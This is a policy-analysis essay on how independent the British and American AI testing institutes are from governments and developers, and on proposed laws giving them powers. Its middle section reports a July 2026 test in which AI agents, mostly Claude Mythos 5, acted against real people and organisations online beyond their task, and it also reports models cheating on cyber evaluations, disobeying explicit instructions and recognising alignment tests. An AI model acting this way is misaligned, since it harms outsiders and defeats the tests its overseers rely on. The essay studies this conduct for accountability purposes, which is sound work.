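According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time the April director was appointed and left. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

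There is no public confirmation that the three have moved, and their names remain undisclosed. But two former officials' November account of informal reporting to the White House fits the plan.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, or that CAISI might soften its findings to please the industry. Cairncross's role makes the worry about politics more concrete. Under the reported plan, he would supervise some of the people testing models, and the September request to keep new models from AISI came from his office.

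Others argue that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI had limited influence where it was. The June order on testing for hacking risks gave the main decision to the NSA and didn't mention CAISI. Reuters now describes CAISI as having a role in the framework that came out of that order, so the move may already have helped. But CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year in November.

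Even if the argument is right, the critics could be right too, because CAISI could become more influential and less credible at the same time. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered its findings, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while CAISI keeps its reports private.

### AISI and its ministers

AISI is formally just as exposed to political interference. A minister renamed it and narrowed its remit in 2025, and another could do the same. However, ministers are not publicly known to have suppressed any of its results, and its publication record makes routine suppression unlikely.

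Political control probably has more effect on what AISI can recommend. When it proposed new technical practices in October 2026, it added that it did not want to make them compulsory. Two months later, the business secretary rejected compulsory testing. Civil servants can't campaign for a law their ministers oppose, so AISI's public position is poor evidence of what its staff think.

### What developers can give and withhold

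ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can buy cars from a dealer, but an institute that wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the company that made it for access.

Developers can also choose which institutes get early access. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts then widely cited AISI's findings. An institute with this advantage has a reason to avoid offending the company that provides it, even if the company never makes a threat.

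AISI did not test a more recent Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, before its release, but it evidently got access afterwards, since the AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes the model in its experiments. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's, whereas in one earlier set of tests AISI could not read GPT-5's. Better access makes AISI's work more reliable, but it also means AISI would lose more if developers withdrew that access.

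Staff also link AISI to developers. By February 2024 AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind, one of the companies it tests. Their knowledge of how developers build and test models is useful, but they may judge former colleagues kindly or hope to work with them again. There is less evidence of people moving from AISI to developers. In the best-known departures of 2026, Geoffrey Irving and others on the alignment team left for a nonprofit. AISI doesn't appear to publish how many staff leave for developers or which staff test a former employer's models.

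Developers also contribute to programmes that AISI or its government runs. Four of them support the Alignment Project. In October 2026, Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported a much larger contribution of up to £200 million in model credits, which OpenAI and Anthropic would offer to a British biosecurity initiative that includes an AI Biosecurity Lab for detecting biological threats. Reuters lists £165 million of public money for the initiative, including £100 million for the lab, so the companies' contribution could be worth more than the public funding listed.

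The credits are worth less than they seem, because a developer can provide access to its own model for less than the list price. They will also encourage the initiative's scientists to build their work around the donors' products. Reuters lists AISI's extra £120 million separately, and nothing suggests that the credits will pay for AISI's tests. The conflict of interest is in the wider government, because AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for biological dangers while other officials will depend on the same two companies for a biosecurity programme that ministers want to succeed.

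Developers can also help an institute politically. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may value competent federal testing, or it may prefer a voluntary federal tester to stricter rules. Either way, CAISI benefits when a company it tests lobbies for CAISI's budget.

### What capture would look like

An industry has captured a public body when that body serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. Close contact alone doesn't prove capture, since AISI could hardly test safeguards without talking to the people who built them. A pattern that favours the industry in what an institute tests, finds and publishes would be better evidence.

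| Possible sign of capture | Public evidence about AISI |
|---|---|
| Milder findings about companies that provide money or access | It has published unfavourable findings about OpenAI and Anthropic, which do both |
| Bad results published too late to matter | It published an important comparison involving GPT-6 Astra about three weeks or more after release |
| Acceptance of a company's explanation for bad behaviour | It disagreed with Anthropic in public |
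| Tests dropped or changed after a company complained | No known case |
| Staff testing a former employer's models | No public information |

The strongest evidence against capture of AISI by the companies it tests is its report on OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI published it seven months after OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and would not have chosen such a damaging title if it had wanted to please a donor.

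AISI has also criticized Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for harmful actions more often than any other model they tested. They also suggest that a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, behaved better partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test. The technology news site XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this awareness or better training explains the improvement. A captured institute would probably have accepted the explanation more favorable to the company.

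The timing of the Astra report is less reassuring. AISI tested the model before release but published the comparison weeks afterwards, and a late result does a developer less harm. AISI may have needed the time to write up its work, or its agreement with OpenAI may have prevented earlier publication.

The public record therefore gives no good evidence that developers have captured AISI, and some evidence that they haven't. It can't rule out subtler effects, such as staff avoiding a test because they expect a company to object. Comparing AISI's results with those of an evaluator that takes nothing from developers, across many of the same models, might reveal such effects, but nobody appears to have done this. Too few of CAISI's findings about American models are public to support a judgement either way.

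### The July 2026 incident

An institute can be free of political and commercial pressure and still make serious mistakes. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models, to compare a new simulated computer network with an older one. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions.

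| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The most serious attempts failed, but AISI acknowledges that several came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on the vigilance of people outside the test. AISI does not count the incident as an escape, because the agents didn't break into its other systems and it had deliberately given them internet access.

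Several of AISI's choices made the incident possible. It wanted to measure what the models could do for a capable attacker, so it gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. Both were common practice in the field. But nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

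AISI accepts that it judged the risk of internet access tolerable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quotes its admission that the behaviour reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". But on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That should have weakened any assumption that the models would stay within the rules, although cheating on a test is much less alarming than acting against strangers.

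General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the software platform where some of the activity took place, and worked with it to clean up and notify users. It also contacted others affected. In its report, AISI specified the faults in its own set-up, which a body concerned mainly with its reputation might have left vague.

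Irregular, a private evaluator and one of AISI's contractors, was less open that summer. It had built the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether the same flaw had affected any other clients, and said its investigation was still going on. Confidentiality agreements may also have limited what it could say, but its customers' rivals would have had good reason to want an answer.

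### The October follow-ups

On 1 October AISI reported that it could resume most of its testing. It had made the security changes it promised after the incident, including a review of how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The help was valuable, but the centre is part of the same government. AISI itself decided that it was ready to restart, and no outside reviewer had yet published a verdict.

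On 23 October AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. They had shared and discussed their findings during the work. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full records of the runs, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the most serious run in a simulation and stopped it just before the model acted against a real person. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and had no part in the exercise, and then let the model continue. They also asked it directly whether its plan would harm anyone.

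With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that its plan was harmful and outside the rules. It still went ahead in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently acted in situations where they said, when asked, that acting would harm real people.

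AISI emphasises the three samples in which Mythos 5 ignored the instruction. They are worrying, but the other 22 also matter, because AISI's original test contained no such instruction and adding one cut the rate from 100% to 12%. Clearer rules also nearly stopped GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in AISI's simulations. There were few Mythos 5 samples, and the instruction came on top of 16 other edits, but these results suggest that a sentence or two in the original prompt might have prevented much of this behaviour.

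That difference in emphasis is a reason to want an outside investigator, since each organisation looks better if the main fault lies with the other's work, whether AISI's test or Anthropic's model. Neither took such a one-sided position. AISI had already listed its own mistakes, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both weak operational security and the behaviour of the company's models. Still, AISI and Anthropic chose which experiments to run and which results to stress.

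AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and was still working out the scope. By the time of the autumn investigation, it was giving METR the records and access it would need. METR does not appear to have published the review by early December, four months after AISI disclosed the incident. AISI had resumed most of its testing two months before then.

METR also has ties to both sides, since it receives funding from AISI and has staff working in Anthropic's offices. Few organisations with the skills for this work have no connection to either. When METR publishes, it should state whether AISI's funding continued during the review and whether AISI could edit the text.

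### How to make the institutes more independent

Better publication rules, outside review, more secure funding and scrutiny by legislators or auditors could all help, but each deals with a different weakness.

| Remedy | Pressure from government | Pressure from developers | The institute's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rules agreed in advance | Helps only if they bind the government too | Helps most | Helps if they cover incidents |
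| Outside review | Helps little if the government picks the reviewer | Helps if the reviewer has no ties to developers | Helps most |
| Fixed-term funding | Protects the budget but not the director | Reduces the need for company money | No direct help |
| Parliamentary or audit-office scrutiny | Helps if officials have to answer | Can expose conflicts of interest | Finds weak procedures, usually late |

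METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) for Anthropic under publication terms that let the company redact any part of the review or veto it completely. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR got better terms for two reviews it published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

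The better terms led to more redactions partly because METR saw more. Jurkovic and colleagues had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November work drew on extensive private data. Readers of the November assessment can't check much of the evidence, but they know it is missing, and METR could still share its main conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

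An institute could adopt similar rules and add a deadline. For example, it could publish its main results within 30 days of a model's release, let the developer remove only trade secrets and instructions for attackers, and mark every removal. AISI's and CAISI's published terms with developers don't include such a rule. CAISI's rule would also need to cover the White House, since an agreement with OpenAI wouldn't stop an official from holding back a report. The rule would need an exception for classified results, and the institute would have to publish how often it used that exception.

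Outside review is the best remedy for incidents like the one in July, provided the institute doesn't choose, pay and brief the reviewer. Another country's institute could do it, perhaps through the international network. Its staff would understand the tests and wouldn't depend on AISI for money, though they might go easy on a partner that could later review them. An institute should also decide in advance which tests must wait for the reviewer's report.

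AISI has more financial security than CAISI. The Star puts AISI's government backing at £360 million, which must cover several years, since estimates of its annual budget range from about £60 million to £80 million. Guaranteed funding for several years would make it harder for a minister to punish an institute for an unwelcome finding, and would make company money less tempting. It wouldn't have kept CAISI's directors in their jobs, because they left while the budget stayed the same. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would protect directors better.

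Legislators can already ask questions, but they don't always get useful answers. Three months after Congress began asking about CAISI's missing reports, CAISI still had not resumed publishing them. Official auditors have more time than legislators and better access to files. Britain's National Audit Office can examine how a department spends its money, and the US Government Accountability Office investigates on behalf of Congress.

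Both audit offices could check when an institute finished a test, when it told the developer, who asked for changes to the report, who decided not to publish, and whether staff had tested a former employer's models. These are ordinary questions about records and conflicts of interest, so neither office would need to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The answers would fill several gaps in the public evidence on capture.

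## Would legal powers make the institutes more effective?

Official auditors could find out whether an institute had yielded to pressure, but it would take a law to get the institute access to a model that a developer refused to share. Legislators could give an institute a permanent legal footing, a right to information, a right to test unreleased models, a power to accredit outside evaluators, or a power to delay releases. American politicians proposed versions of all five in 2026, though none appears to have become law by early December. Under these proposals, most of the stronger powers would go to somebody other than CAISI.

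| Power | A leading American proposal | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent legal footing | H.R. 9363 | CAISI |
| Right to information | FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Right to test before release | Secure AI Act | The NSA |
| Accrediting evaluators | FRONTIER Act | The new under secretary |
| Suspending a model | FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of a longer draft they had published seven weeks earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under that draft, CAISI's director would have licensed AI auditors and received reports of safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act gives both jobs to the new under secretary and doesn't mention CAISI, according to *The FRONTIER Act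 Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post objects that the bill creates this office in one line of its definitions, authorises no money or special hiring powers for it, and gives it 180 days to write the main rules.

### A permanent legal footing

CAISI has more support in Congress as a voluntary body than as a regulator. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, which would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current funding. Obernolte, its sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. A Senate bill would authorise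 CAISI to promote voluntary standards, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

A statute would make it harder for one Commerce Secretary to abolish CAISI or change its purpose. It wouldn't necessarily protect the staff, because under the June draft the Secretary would still choose the director. It also wouldn't guarantee access to models. Under the same draft, CAISI would do its own assessments using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and the auditors' reports.

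Britain has no equivalent bill. Ministers once promised AISI a statutory footing, but the business secretary has since rejected compulsory testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop an American company from releasing the model everywhere else first.

### What three states already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law protects employees who report certain risks.

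New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. ML Strategies' *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026) summarises it as a set of duties on transparency, safety and incident reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

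Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster, another law firm, writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits are annual and begin in 2028.

These laws mostly make existing good practice compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank comparison of state and foreign rules, found that the states' most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The laws still have some value because a developer can no longer quietly drop its framework. But a developer could comply with all of them and still refuse to let CAISI or AISI test any of its models.

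Congress might also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new" transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks. But Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes like the three already passed (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), so it isn't clear how much of them would survive. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping override of state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

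### Rights to test and to stop a model

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to their most advanced models at least 21 days before they go on the market. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the government could neither withhold approval nor make the developer fix anything. Twenty-one days would be too short for the full series of tests in AISI's 2024 pilot. The NSA also keeps most of its findings secret, so CAISI and external evaluators would get only what it chose to share.

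Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, has proposed a larger role for civilians, in which NIST would set binding standards, government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggests in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing whether models help with weapons may need national security expertise, while outside evaluators may know more about agents that deceive their operators. The plan has no legislative text, and its penalties are undecided.

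Several proposals would let officials stop a model altogether. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block releases. A House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the homeland security department order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

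The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk partly as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

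This procedure would restrain the government as well as developers, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by following it. In 2026 the administration reportedly held back several models without publishing an order or its reasons. Under the bill, the administration would have to state its grounds and the conditions for lifting the order, and send the order to Congress. Officials could still make informal requests or act on other legal grounds, but a developer that refused a request would know what the government had to prove.

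### Who would judge the auditors?

The June draft gives the most detail on how to license AI auditors. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how they would assess each kind of catastrophic risk. Developers would have to give auditors unredacted material, and auditors would have to disclose any limits on their access. An auditor would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The director could order extra audits to check earlier findings.

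An institute could do parts of this job well. Its staff run similar tests, so they can recognise a weak one, and they could repeat a sample of an auditor's work. But AISI would have a conflict of interest because it would be licensing its own contractors. Disqualifying Rethink Priorities, its largest known supplier of tests, would be awkward. CAISI has fewer such ties, but it also has less money and fewer staff for inspections.

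A strict independence test might also leave few firms to license, since METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all have some tie to developers. If the test were lenient enough to admit all three, the public could learn little about a firm's independence from its licence.

Who chooses the auditor matters as much as whether the auditor is licensed, because a company could pick a friendly one. The June draft requires each large developer to "retain" a licensed auditor, which seems to let the company pick a firm and presumably pay it. Listed American companies choose their financial auditors in much the same way, although a public board inspects the audit firms. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would assign the auditor, but developers would join it voluntarily. Congress could combine the two ideas by making audits compulsory and having the clearinghouse assign the auditors.

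The clearinghouse would still be exposed to political pressure. Its proponents argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They want Congress to ensure that agencies can at least oversee private auditors properly, but a White House that could pressure an agency could also pressure a clearinghouse under direct government oversight. The FRONTIER Act would add a modest safeguard by having the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditors were staying independent of the industry.

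Campaigners and sponsors disagree about who should do the auditing at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must start, because no private market exists yet, and could hand the work over gradually as one develops. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) prefers private auditors from the beginning because it considers them more agile than a federal regulator. AISI's experience supports the second view somewhat, since competition for its test contracts seems to have grown. But building a hacking test is a narrower job than judging how a whole company manages catastrophic risk. CAISI couldn't take on that broader job with its current budget either. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries.

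### What developers have asked for

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The company has also called for more support for CAISI, but CAISI could receive that support without having any power over OpenAI.

Other support for legislation has also been selective. Two technology trade groups praised the June draft for renewing a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, which has little to do with licensed auditors. Six companies promised in the September accord to hire outside auditors, so they might not mind a compulsory audit much. They would probably care more about a rule that stopped them from choosing the auditor.

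Campaign groups consider such promises inadequate. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked for government standards that companies must follow and for mandatory, independent audits.

### Lessons from car safety

In the United States, car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can order a recall if a car later proves defective. According to the clearinghouse proposal, consumers nowhere rely simply on car makers' own safety assessments, but American consumers come closer to doing so than this suggests.

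This arrangement has much of what supporters want for AI. Every manufacturer faces the same standards, and none can deny the agency access, because the agency buys its test cars from dealers. It therefore has little reason to soften a bad result to keep access. A legal right to test would put an AI institute in a similar position. It would also protect a cooperative developer from being the only one to bear the cost and embarrassment of a test.

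Car safety also shows how legal duties can make companies less candid. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million penalty for failing to report a deadly ignition-switch defect promptly, although some employees had known about the problem for years. A 2008 company presentation had advised staff to avoid writing words such as "defect". AI developers might become just as guarded. A law could compel OpenAI to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make an engineer speculate about where a safeguard is weak, as developers' staff could do in their regular meetings with AISI. The General Motors case also supports legal powers, however, because without a duty to report there would have been no penalty.

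Opponents also worry about legal delay, and the history of airbags supports them. Federal officials first proposed requiring automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969. After lawsuits and several changes of policy, airbags became compulsory in all new cars only from the 1998 model year. An AI rule that took even a tenth as long would take effect several generations of AI models late.

Rules can also make the wrong test hard to replace. The American airbag standard used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers fitted airbags powerful enough to protect such a man. Some of those airbags killed children and small adults, and NHTSA loosened the test in 1997. AI tests become outdated much faster than crash tests, so a law should not specify them. It should give the institute a right of access and let it change what it measures. Under the June draft, the transparency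 and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which is another partial remedy.

The comparison with cars is less useful for judging whether researchers would leave an institute that became an enforcement agency. Some probably would if they had joined to study models and ended up preparing legal cases. But CAISI has lost several leaders without having any enforcement powers, and AISI lost much of its alignment team. Pay, politics and the chance to do research elsewhere may matter more than legal status.

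The comparison with car regulation is weakest on timing. NHTSA can wait until a car is on sale because it can recall a dangerous one. A developer can withdraw a closed model even faster, by switching off access, but can't recall an open-weight one. A power to delay release is therefore easiest to justify for open-weight models. An AI agent can also cause harm inside the developer's own systems before any release. The FRONTIER Act's power to restrict internal use addresses this danger, which car regulators don't face.

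### Splitting the roles

The people who test a model needn't be the ones who punish its developer, though the arguments about candour and staff both assume they are. Another car scandal shows how the roles can be separated. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, found that some Volkswagen diesels polluted far more on the road than in official laboratory tests. The cars' software could recognise a test, much as AI models sometimes can. The researchers had no power over Volkswagen, but regulators did. The company admitted what the software was for after regulators refused to approve its next year's diesels without an explanation.

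For AI, a regulator could hold the right of access, license auditors and suspend models, while an institute tested the models, advised the regulator and funded outside evaluators. South Korea already keeps its institute apart from the ministry that can impose fines. This split would also avoid the kind of double role that Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists criticised in the NSA. But the regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to understand the institute's advice, and Britain and the United States already struggle to keep such staff in even one organisation.

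The institute and the regulator would also have to agree on what the institute passes on. Developers would treat its staff as inspectors and say as little as possible if it reported every conversation, but if it reported nothing, the regulator might learn of a danger only after an accident. The FRONTIER Act's rule for auditors could serve as a model. It requires an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If an institute had the same duty, developers would know in advance which findings it had to report.
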